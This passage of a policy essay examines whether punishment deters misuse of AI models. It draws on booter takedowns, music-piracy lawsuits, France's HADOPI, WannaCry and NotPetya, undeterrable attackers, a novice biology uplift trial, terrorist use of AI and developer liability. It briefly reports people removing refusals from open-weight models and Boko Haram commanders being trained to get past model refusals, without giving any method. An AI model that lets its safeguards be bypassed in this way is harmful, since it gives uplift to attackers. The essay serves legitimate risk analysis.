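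Search adverts were one of the cheapest measures against booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, and appear to have been one of the most effective. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Growth in Britain resumed a few months after the adverts ended. Collier and colleagues think the adverts worked mainly on newcomers, many of whom believed that using a booter was more or less legal.

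A much bigger crackdown began in December 2022, when the FBI and its partners seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating, and US prosecutors charged six people. In May 2023 police seized another 13 addresses. British police also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) tracked the results using four sets of attack records and traffic to the seized sites.

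Attacks fell by 20–40% after the first wave, but for six weeks at most. Some of the fall may have been seasonal, since attacks often decline around Christmas. The second wave had no clear effect. Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters in the second wave came back, typically within two days. Some operators had prepared for a seizure. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), a study of the 2018 seizures, found that one booter's replacement address, which had stood unused since June 2018, was among the world's million most visited sites three days after the seizure.

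The booters that returned had 80–90% fewer visits than before, but the number of attacks recovered. Customers had probably found other sellers or other methods. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves.

Still, 23 of the 48 operators in the first wave never came back, and one told customers the income was too risky to rely on. Users of a popular hacking forum also became more worried about arrest than five years earlier. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) argues it would be a win if booters changed from an easy tool for teenagers into a niche service for committed criminals. That seems right for booters, because most of their customers are not committed criminals.

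### Songs that anyone could copy

File sharing is a closer parallel to open models, because people share perfect copies that nobody can recall. In September 2003 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents the major American record companies, began suing people who shared music online.

The lawsuits appeared to reduce music downloading sharply. In spring 2003, 29% of American internet users, about 35 million people, told interviewers that they downloaded music. By the end of the year, the figure was 14%, about 18 million people, according to ClickZ's *Music Downloading Demand Dramatically Declines*. Pew Research Center's *Sharp decline in music file swappers* reported from the same survey that a fifth of those who still downloaded music said they did so less often because of the lawsuits.

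Each downloader's actual risk of being sued was tiny. The RIAA had sued nearly 400 people by January 2004, and most of those who settled paid between $2,500 and $7,500, according to CBS News. That is about one lawsuit for every 90,000 downloaders. If each lawsuit cost the defendant $5,000, the expected cost per downloader was about 6 cents. People were evidently not responding to the actual odds. The publicity may have made a lawsuit seem far more likely than it was, or many downloaders may have first learned from it that they were breaking the law.

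Some people may also have kept downloading but stopped admitting it. At least some of the change was real, though. comScore, which measured what people ran on their computers, estimated that the popular file-sharing program KaZaA lost more than 5 million active users between November 2003 and February 2004, as Pew Research Center reported.

By early 2004 the number of people who said they downloaded music had climbed back to 23 million. Pew Research Center attributed the rise to new paid services and, in some cases, to people switching to less conspicuous file-sharing programs. The survey also counted legal downloads, so it doesn't show how many people had gone back to piracy.

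In *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity*, Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006) tracked what more than 2,000 people actually shared, which avoided relying on answers that might be dishonest. The legal threats affected people who shared many files much more than those who shared few, which makes sense because the record companies had said they were targeting major offenders. But plenty of music remained available, because one remaining copy could supply any number of downloaders.

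### Sweden's six months

The cleanest test comes from Sweden, where a new law on 1 April 2009 allowed copyright owners to ask a court for the identity of a suspected file sharer. *Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang, 2010) reports that Swedish internet traffic fell by 40% overnight.

*Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014), the final version of the study, compared Sweden with Norway and Finland. It estimated that over six months the law reduced internet traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36%. Piracy must have fallen by more than 16%, because the traffic figure includes everything else people do online. If file sharing made up about half of all traffic, as it did in Germany, piracy fell by roughly a third.

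Six months later the effect had almost disappeared. In the 2010 version of the paper, traffic was 22.5% lower than expected in the first three months and 14.3% lower in the next three, and by the end of the year the researchers could detect no difference. No court had yet convicted anyone under the law, and several internet providers had said they would destroy the records that could identify their customers. According to TorrentFreak (2014), Adermon and Liang blame the decline on the few and slow court cases, and suggest that a lasting effect would require convictions.

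This supports the idea that people stop fearing a penalty when they never see anyone receive it. But the traffic figures may exaggerate how far piracy recovered, because Spotify, a legal streaming service that also generates internet traffic, was growing quickly in Sweden at the time. Digital music sales stayed high after traffic had returned to normal. The law may have pushed people to try a legal service, which some then preferred.

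### France's thirteen million warnings

Under a 2009 law known as HADOPI, after the agency that enforced it, France tried warning file sharers before punishing them. The agency emailed a file sharer after the first offence it detected, sent a registered letter after the second, and could refer a third to the criminal courts.

*The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) found that French iTunes sales rose 22–25% more than sales in five other European countries. Sales rose 30% for heavily pirated genres, such as rap, but only 7% for genres that people seldom pirated. An international record-industry body paid one of the researchers to present the results, but the difference between genres is what one would expect if France's anti-piracy law had reduced piracy.

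However, the rise began in the spring of 2009, while parliament was still debating the law and about 18 months before the agency sent its first warning. So experience of enforcement can't have caused it. The publicity more likely did, perhaps along with the agency's later campaign to promote legal services.

*Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014) surveyed French internet users and found no substantial deterrent effect. People who thought they were likely to get caught were no less likely to pirate. Those who knew many other pirates tended to move to channels that the agency didn't monitor, such as direct downloads. A later paper by three of the same researchers, *La réponse graduée de l'Hadopi a-t-elle eu des effets sur le piratage* (Darmon, Dejean and Pénard, 2016), found some deterrent effect on music piracy. For films and series,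 the law seemed to work mainly by informing people and promoting legal services.

The agency was more positive about its own work. Hadopi's *Bilan d'activité 2019* reports nearly 13 million warnings since the agency's creation and says that in 70% of cases the agency saw no further offence after the first. Some of these people may have continued undetected, because the law required the agency to monitor at random, so it could easily miss a second offence, and it could not see people who had moved to other channels.

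Very few cases reached a court. By late 2017 the agency had sent more than nine million first warnings and courts had convicted 189 people, about one for every 48,000 first warnings, according to TorrentFreak (2017). TorrentFreak (2020) reported that the agency cost taxpayers €82 million over ten years and its cases produced €87,000 in fines, although the agency said its main aim was to educate people.

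### Drug buyers who changed markets

Online drug markets connect dealers with buyers through websites that hide where the site and its users are. In October 2013 the FBI closed Silk Road, the first large one, and a successor called Silk Road 2.0 opened about a month later. In November 2014 an international police action, Operation Onymous, closed that market and several others. Collier and colleagues cite a study by Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, who found that the number of active dealers fell for about two months afterwards and drug purchases fell by less, with no lasting effect on the trade.

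Harsh sentences did no better. In another study that Collier and colleagues cite, Ladegaard found that drug markets' revenue seemed to rise after high-profile sentencing decisions. Potential customers may have learned of the markets from news coverage.

Police have sometimes used displacement to their advantage. In 2017 Dutch police secretly took control of a market called Hansa shortly before American authorities closed its larger rival, AlphaBay. AlphaBay's users flocked to Hansa, where the police were collecting evidence about them. Five years later British police set up fake booters for a different reason, to make customers wonder whether any booter was safe to use. Operations like these work only when offenders need to find a market and trust it.

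### Tools that escaped for good

Booters and drug markets are services, so police can close them. They can't do that to a program that many people have already copied.

Fear of punishment seems to have helped spread Mirai, a program that takes over poorly secured devices, such as internet-connected cameras, and uses them to attack websites. One of its creators published the code on a hacking forum on 30 September 2016, apparently because he feared arrest and wanted an innocent explanation for having a copy. Three weeks later, an attack using Mirai hit the internet company Dyn and made Twitter, PayPal and Netflix unavailable to many people.

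Police identified the three men who wrote Mirai, and in September 2018 an American court sentenced them to probation and community service. The penalty was light because they had helped with other investigations. But no one could take back the code, and other criminals have built new versions of it ever since.

EternalBlue caused much more damage. It was an exploit, code that uses a software flaw to break into a computer, and it worked on most versions of Windows. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed it for spying. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw in March 2017. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit online, and from then on anyone could use it.

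On 12 May attackers released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of England's hospital trusts. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, slowed it sharply within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before spreading. The attackers collected about $140,000 in ransom, a tiny fraction of the damage they caused.

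NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers planted it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread through company networks using EternalBlue and stolen passwords. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no way to recover their files. It crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, among many others, and the White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

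Investigators identified those responsible fairly quickly. The United States blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017 and Russia for NotPetya two months later. American prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok over WannaCry in 2018 and two more North Koreans in 2021. In 2020 they charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. None of the nine appears to have stood trial. Ukrainian police arrested a man in 2017 for sharing copies of NotPetya online, but they didn't accuse him of launching the attack.

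The Shadow Brokers, who leaked EternalBlue, have also escaped punishment, since no government has publicly identified them. Two NSA workers went to prison for taking secret files home, but prosecutors charged neither with giving the exploit to the group. Criminals kept using EternalBlue for years against computers that lacked Microsoft's patch.

### Who stopped and who carried on

Casual offenders reacted most strongly to crackdowns. Millions of Americans said they had stopped downloading music after a few hundred lawsuits, and a few thousand pounds' worth of adverts seem to have halted the growth of attacks on Britain for months. Many of these people had little at stake and may not have realised they were breaking the law. They are also easy to catch, as Vu and colleagues found that only about 2% of visits to seized booters came through a service that hid the visitor's address. But the fear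 tended to fade within weeks or months unless people saw others punished or found something legal to use instead.

People who made money from crime reacted less. Police seem to have driven out the less committed booter operators first. Almost half of the operators gave up after the first of two waves of seizures, but none of those targeted in the second did. Vu and colleagues mention that the ransomware gang LockBit, which had far more money at stake, reappeared a week after an international operation against it. Repeated seizures still raise costs for such people, who have to buy new addresses and win back customers.

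There is no public evidence that charges against attackers who worked for a state led to a trial or made them stop. North Korean hackers were still stealing billions in 2026, eight years after the first charges over WannaCry. Deterrence may have prevented some attacks that nobody knows about, but evidence of this is hard to find in these cases.

### How far the comparison applies to AI models

Casual misuse of AI models is the closest match to the use of booter services. A teenager who makes a sexual image of a classmate with a free model may not know that it's a serious crime, much as many booter customers thought they were doing nothing illegal. Adverts and warnings might well deter him. They would do much less to deter a man planning a ransomware attack, who already knows that it's illegal.

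Police could also carry out similar seizures in AI, by closing a company that knowingly runs open models for criminals or a shop that sells stolen access to hosted ones. The booter studies suggest that this would cut misuse for a few weeks and drive some sellers out. But unlike a booter's customers, who have to return to a website for each attack, someone who has downloaded a model never has to go back to the supplier.

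Private use of a model is also harder to detect than file sharing. File sharers had to connect to strangers' computers, which revealed an internet address that copyright owners could record. The French agency HADOPI could send millions of warnings only because those addresses were visible. Someone who only runs a model at home doesn't reveal an address in this way, so an agency wouldn't know whom to warn.

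Legal alternatives won't help much either. Much of the lasting decline in music piracy came from services such as iTunes and Spotify, which gave people what they wanted at a price they would pay. Fraudsters and extortionists want other people's money, which no lawful service can offer them.

EternalBlue is the better comparison for serious cyberattacks, but unlike a capable model, it relied on one flaw, so Microsoft could protect every customer who installed a single update. A capable model can look for new flaws after defenders fix the old ones, so they have to keep working for as long as anyone uses the model.

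A drop in crime that lasts only a few weeks is also more useful for some crimes than others. If police cut denial-of-service attacks by a third for six weeks, they spare thousands of people a disrupted game or a broken website, and they can repeat the operation next year. A six-week drop would do less to prevent a biological attack, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon can wait until it ends.

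## Which misusers will no penalty deter?

Some people are undeterrable, meaning they would carry out an attack whatever the penalty. They may expect to die in the attack, may not care what happens afterwards, or may live where no court can reach them. In Becker's terms, the penalty S matters very little to the first two groups, and the probability p of punishment is almost zero for the third. Judgment-proof people, who have no money to lose, are different because the threat of prison can still deter them.

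Courts can rarely punish hackers who work for hostile governments, but these hackers usually want money or secrets. Among the people no penalty will deter, those who want to kill on a large scale matter most.

### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what people whom no penalty would deter could do with a very destructive technology. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had discovered that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough to make one.

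Governments could try to keep the discovery secret, but other scientists would soon make it themselves or leak it. Governments could then ban the materials. Even in the version of the scenario that Bostrom calls optimistic, governments execute people on the spot for possessing the materials, and extortionists, nihilists and people who want to see what happens still destroy many cities. Enforcing the ban also requires paid informants, frequent raids and constant monitoring.

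Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. Their motives might include hatred, revenge or delusion. Such people can be rare and his argument still applies. If each person has some small chance of wanting to do this, a large enough population will almost certainly include some who do.

The danger also depends on how hard the act is and how much damage it does. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years if the same team could use that year to make a disease that killed billions after a single release.

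Bostrom leaves open whether any such technology exists. Nielsen's reply, *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), describes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing stays as limited as it is now. Nielsen sees a range of positions between the two. He warns against taking much comfort from nobody having stumbled on such a weapon, because people who understand how something works can search for dangerous designs far more efficiently than by chance.

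He also recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, thought anyone who had the plutonium could build a crude bomb alarmingly easily. The scarcity of plutonium has therefore protected the world more than the secrecy of bomb designs. An AI model can supply knowledge but not plutonium, so it adds most to the danger where knowledge is the main obstacle.

### What punishment changes in the arithmetic

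Suppose 100 million people could use a tool to attempt a mass killing, and one in a million of them is undeterrable. That leaves 100 people, however severe the law. If each of them tries once and has a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is

100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1% = 1

If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

Punishment could still prevent most of the attacks. Suppose another 900 people would attack without a penalty, but the threat of prison stops all of them. The penalty would then cut the number of people who try from 1,000 to 100, and the expected number who succeed from about 10 to one. That still leaves the 63% chance of a mass killing.

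| Factor | In the example | What the threat of punishment does |
|---|---|---|
| People able to use the tool | 100 million | Nothing, once copies are public |
| Would-be attackers whom a penalty can dissuade | 900 | Stops some or all of them |
| Undeterrable attackers | 100 | Nothing |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | Little |

Reducing the chance of success does affect the last 100. If each attacker's chance fell from 1% to 0.1%, the expected number of successful attacks would be 0.1, and the chance of at least one would be about 10%. Criminal law can achieve some of this by letting police arrest people while they prepare, but only if somebody notices them in time. In August 2026 Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack, possibly with AI's help, according to ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb*.

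The numbers in the example are invented, and the result depends heavily on the first one, the number of people who can use the tool. If only a million people had the skill and equipment, one undeterrable person would remain and the expected number of attacks would be 0.01. Bostrom's argument is therefore much weaker while an attack is difficult. A model that gives real uplift strengthens the argument by increasing both the number of people who can try and their chances of success.

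Nobody knows what share of people no penalty would deter, but even carefully screened groups include some. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing himself and 149 others. No prison sentence could have deterred him. Investigators have blamed only a handful of airliner crashes on pilots who meant to crash, which suggests that such people are very rare.

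### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill on a huge scale and had the money to try. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring thousands. Bostrom notes that Aum and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and thinks they would probably have used them.

Japan had the death penalty, and some members of Aum Shinrikyo had already committed murders punishable by death. In June 1994 the group released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people, and police at first suspected a local man. By the following March, police were preparing to raid Aum's buildings. Its leaders ordered the Tokyo subway attack largely to disrupt that raid, so the prospect of punishment seems to have hastened the attack rather than preventing it. Japan executed 13 members in July 2018,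 more than 23 years after the subway attack.

Aum also failed at biological weapons, though it employed trained scientists and spent years on the work. There is no evidence that its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin killed anyone. Its anthrax came from a harmless strain that vets use in vaccines. This supports the view that intent and money are not enough to mount a deadly biological attack, but it is less reassuring if a good adviser could have pointed out such mistakes.

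The anthrax letters of 2001 suggest that the chance of punishment, p, may be low even when police do all they can. In September and October, somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses and spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a scientist to whom the government later paid a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

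In August 2008, nearly seven years after the anthrax attacks, the Justice Department named Bruce Ivins, who worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, as the culprit. He had killed himself days earlier, as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. Relatively few people had access to the strain used, which should have made the attacker easier to find than most.

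Aum's leaders pressed on even though they knew the police were coming. But Ivins, if he was guilty, may have expected to get away with it, in which case quicker and more reliable attribution might have stopped him.

### Evidence on terrorists and mass attackers

The criminologists Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero studied aircraft hijackings worldwide from 1931 to 2003. They found that measures against hijacking reduced attempts by people without terrorist aims, such as those who wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba, but had no significant effect on terrorist hijackings. In a later study of Northern Ireland, LaFree, Dugan and Raven Korte examined six British measures against political violence between 1969 and 1992. Only one, a huge deployment of troops in 1972, was followed by a significant fall in attacks. On the whole, they found more evidence that harsh measures provoked further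 violence than that they deterred it.

Many mass attackers don't expect to live to stand trial. In Jillian Peterson and James Densley's database of American mass shooters from 1966 to 2019, about 30% had been suicidal before the attack, and another 39% were suicidal during it. Someone may be able to talk a suicidal person out of an attack or get him treatment, but the threat of a long sentence is unlikely to deter him.

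This research is limited to hijackings, bombings and shootings, because attacks with biological weapons are far too rare for statistical analysis. Researchers also can't count the people who considered an attack but gave up because they feared prison.

A terrorist group also includes people who do fear punishment. In a 2002 study for the research organisation RAND, Paul Davis and Brian Jenkins argued that governments should treat such a group as a system of leaders, financiers, suppliers and supporters, many of whom have something to lose even if the person carrying the bomb does not. This is a good reason to keep severe penalties for people who help. But a capable model could weaken the effect of those penalties by doing a helper's job. A group that needs a chemist has to recruit one, who may refuse or go to the police, and using a downloaded model instead avoids both risks.

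### Making success unlikely

Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. Someone willing to die may still hold back if the attack will probably fail. If they attack anyway, denial still protects people because the attack is more likely to fail. After the Germanwings crash, many airlines required two people in the cockpit at all times, a rule that could protect passengers even if it deterred no one.

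The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that hijackings fell after American airports introduced metal detectors in 1973. Their data covered international terrorism, so their result is more encouraging than that of Dugan and colleagues. But other kinds of hostage-taking increased, apparently because some terrorists switched to easier targets. Denial therefore works best when the alternatives are less deadly, as when someone gives up on a contagious disease and uses a knife instead.

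Safeguards on a hosted model are a form of denial, because they can block help even to someone who doesn't fear arrest. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of this protection. Denial then has to come from outside the model, such as from controls on materials.

### Few attackers, simple tools

Most terrorists use knives, vehicles, guns or home-made bombs. Sceptics conclude that terrorists want tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to get, and that they adopt new ways of communicating much faster than new weapons. Al-Qaeda spent heavily on chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s without showing that it could use them effectively. Officials have warned of terrorist cyberattacks for years, but nobody has confidently attributed a destructive one to a terrorist organisation.

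CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* likewise predicts that terrorists will rely on commercial and open-source tools, and that the effects will build up gradually. Broekaert and Clarke, who study how Islamic State innovates, find that AI makes the worst cases more severe but makes more likely ones, such as propaganda or attack planning, only moderately worse. They also say that small gains can accumulate.

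Exaggerating the danger also does harm. It can divert governments' limited money and attention, and the fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Still, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) observes that AI developers and government testers now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible possibility.

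One reply to the sceptics is right that a downloaded model with its refusals removed is the sort of tool terrorists like, because it is cheap, easy to get and easy to use, and no company watches what they do with it. But growing and spreading a dangerous microbe is still hard physical work, and a group that values reliability may not trust instructions it can't check. If terrorists do prefer simple tools, AI is more likely to help them build better bombs than cause epidemics, at least at first.

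### A laboratory test with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that provides the best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with the physical work. The trial recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that doctors use in gene therapy.

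The researchers let 76 participants use the ordinary internet and gave the other 77 access to leading AI models as well. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

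Neither difference was statistically significant, but people with AI got further through the intermediate steps, and those of them who grew cells did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would make AI a hindrance, to 2.62.

Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to handle equipment. The models also often gave wrong answers about which pieces of DNA and which chemicals to use, and a beginner may not notice these errors.

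The trial is good evidence that these models could not turn a beginner into a competent virologist in a couple of months, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. If a 1.4-fold improvement applied to the attackers in the worked example, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 1 to 1.4.

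The trial also left out obstacles an attacker would face. The participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they could tackle the tasks separately. But the trial tested only novices, and people with scientific training, like some of Aum's members, might get more out of a model because they can spot its mistakes.

The models in the trial are now old. Participants began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. The companies' safety classifiers were off, which made the models more like downloaded ones. By mid-2026 anyone could download GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that was probably more capable than those in the trial. Only another trial could show whether it would help a beginner more in a laboratory.

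### Attackers who have already used AI

Terrorists and other violent attackers already use AI for simpler work. *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, counts more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. It links these cases to at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. Some of the attackers might have managed just as well without AI, so this link doesn't mean AI caused the deaths.

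The organisation's announcement doesn't name the tools, so the count doesn't show how many cases involved open models. The case with the best public record involved a closed one. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the group behind the November 2025 explosion in New Delhi had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making. According to the charges described by Small Wars Journal (2026), the attack killed eleven people, and the cell included medical professionals, one of whom drove the vehicle. The driver died in the explosion and so could not be punished, but prosecutors could charge the people accused of helping him.

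GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, lists further cases from 2025. A man used AI to plan an explosion in Las Vegas that January and died by suicide in it. In Finland, a 16-year-old used AI to prepare for a school stabbing. GNET cautions that it is hard to tell how much AI contributed to any of these cases. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) also reports a sharp rise in such cases that year.

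The most detailed account of an organised group using AI comes from northeast Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises a study by Antonia Juelich, who interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram. They said both of its main factions had set up special units to use AI, and that foreign jihadists had trained selected commanders, including in how to get past the models' refusals. One former fighter said they had learned from using AI that it sometimes made sense to send 20 men instead of 200.

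These are the recollections of former members, and Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's attacks. The former members described conventional uses, such as designing bombs and planning raids, though some were open to weapons that could cause mass casualties. The tools they named included DeepSeek and Meta AI, whose makers have both released open-weight models. But the units managed accounts and paid subscriptions, which suggests they used hosted services rather than running their own copies.

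None of these cases clearly involved a model that the attackers ran themselves. Hosted services may have been good enough. When Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 open and closed models, about a third of the answers gave a would-be attacker useful help beyond what a web search easily finds. So far, there is little public evidence that open weights have made terrorists more dangerous.

However, the absence of such cases is weak evidence that none exist, because investigators may never learn that an attacker ran a model at home. Attackers also have more reason to switch to downloaded models as hosted ones get better at refusing their requests. Switching would remove their requests to hosted services, which can be one of the few early signs of an attack that no penalty would deter.

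## Can the developer be made to pay instead?

A person who attacks a hospital with a downloaded model may be anonymous, penniless or out of reach abroad. The model's developer can usually be found and has some money, and it chose to publish the weights. Some lawyers and politicians therefore want to let victims sue the developer under tort law, the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause. A large company also meets Shavell's conditions for liability better than most misusers do, because victims can find it and it can pay more.

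Making the developer pay for misuse is meant partly to compensate victims and partly to influence the developer. A company that expects to pay has a reason to test a model thoroughly, leave dangerous material out of its training data, or keep the weights private.

### A hospital attacked with a modified model

Suppose an American company publishes a capable open-weight model that it has trained to refuse hacking requests. A volunteer trains the refusals out and uploads the altered version under a pseudonym. A criminal abroad uses it to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom. The hospital turns ambulances away, a patient dies on the longer journey, and the hospital loses $40 million. Police never catch the criminal, so the hospital and the patient's family sue the developer.

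Victims' most obvious claim is negligence. They have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached this duty by acting carelessly, and that this caused a kind of loss the law compensates.

American courts are reluctant to require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. The developer had no dealings with the hospital and never knew the attacker existed. The family would reply that the developer created the risk by publishing the model, and so was more than a bystander.

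Breach may be harder to prove. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil compares it to breach in a road accident case. A court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or should have made the trip at all. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, so a developer that had done the usual tests and safety training would probably win even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. The family's real complaint is that the company published the weights, and a court might never examine that decision.

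The family also has to show that the patient would have lived if the developer had been more careful. The developer will argue that the attacker could have downloaded another model that was just as good. It may also be impossible to prove which model he used, because the developer has no record of his requests.

Even then, the developer can argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. But under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a careless party remains liable if its conduct was careless because of the risk of such a crime. If the company's own tests had shown the model was good at hacking, it would struggle to call the attack unforeseeable. This gives developers a reason not to test. a16z proposes that developers should not face greater liability for looking into harmful uses or for reporting failures to the government.

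American courts also often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. The family could claim for the death, but the hospital might recover little of its $40 million.

Both could also sue under product liability law, arguing that the model's design was defective. In many states they would have to describe a safer design that the developer could reasonably have used. Stronger refusals may not qualify, since the volunteer could have removed those too. Filtering the training data is a better candidate because it is harder to undo, but it could also make the model worse at defending computers. A court might treat a model with private weights as a different product rather than a safer design. Courts also haven't settled whether software counts as a product, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a defect claim against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead.

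David Evan Harris, who used to work at Meta, wanted the law to make developers liable for reasonably foreseeable misuse. He wrote in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (2023) that it was "unclear at best" whether anyone was liable for wrongdoing that open-weight models enable. That still seems right, as no American court appears to have made an open-weight developer pay for a crime someone else committed with its model.

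### What happened when victims sued gun makers

Gun makers have long faced similar claims, since they also sell a lawful product that strangers use in crimes. In 1999 a federal jury in Brooklyn found several of them negligent in how they distributed handguns. Two years later, in *Hamilton v. Beretta*, New York's highest court held that the makers did not owe people shot with illegally obtained guns a duty to take care in distributing them, partly because too many steps separated the makers from the shootings.

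Dozens of cities also sued, and in 2005 Congress stopped most such cases with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which protects makers and dealers from lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns. The Act has exceptions, including one for companies that knowingly break sales or marketing laws. Victims can also sue over a defective gun, but if someone fired it deliberately in a crime, the law treats that crime as the sole cause of the injury. A similar rule for AI would end the family's product liability claim.

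After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, nine victims' families sued Remington, which made the rifle, over its marketing. Connecticut's supreme court let that claim proceed in 2019. Remington was bankrupt by 2022, when its insurers agreed to pay the families $73 million. But in 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a lawsuit in which Mexico accused gun makers of helping traffickers supply its drug cartels.

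Weil attributes the gun makers' immunity mainly to politics, but he also sees a real difference between guns and AI. Nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers can build safeguards against misuse. This difference is much smaller for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

The gun cases are good evidence that an industry can persuade Congress to block this kind of claim. They provide little evidence about deterrence, because the Act stopped most lawsuits before anyone could see whether the suits made gun makers more careful.

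### American duties to disclose and duties to pay

Several American AI laws are sometimes described as holding developers accountable, but most of them require developers to disclose information, not to compensate victims.

California's SB 1047 would have gone further. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and the state's attorney general could have sued them after a disaster. Weil recounts that Anthropic opposed the bill as then written and asked the state to focus "on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how risky their use was. By July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive was calling for mandatory tests before release.

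A year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. A developer that publishes an honest plan, follows it and reports incidents on time has complied with these duties even if its model contributes to a death. The disclosures might still help the patient's family in an ordinary negligence case, for example by revealing that the developer ignored its own plan. But the main duties in both states apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so they don't cover volunteers or smaller developers.

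| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main duty of the developer | Could a victim claim damages under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | No, the attorney general would have sued |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety plan and report incidents | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed, due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety plan and report incidents | No |
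| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Publish plans, report incidents and undergo audits | No such right in its main safety duties |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 | Take reasonable care and pay for defects | Yes |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Introduced in the Senate in October 2026 | Answer for hacking by AI agents | It would create civil liability |

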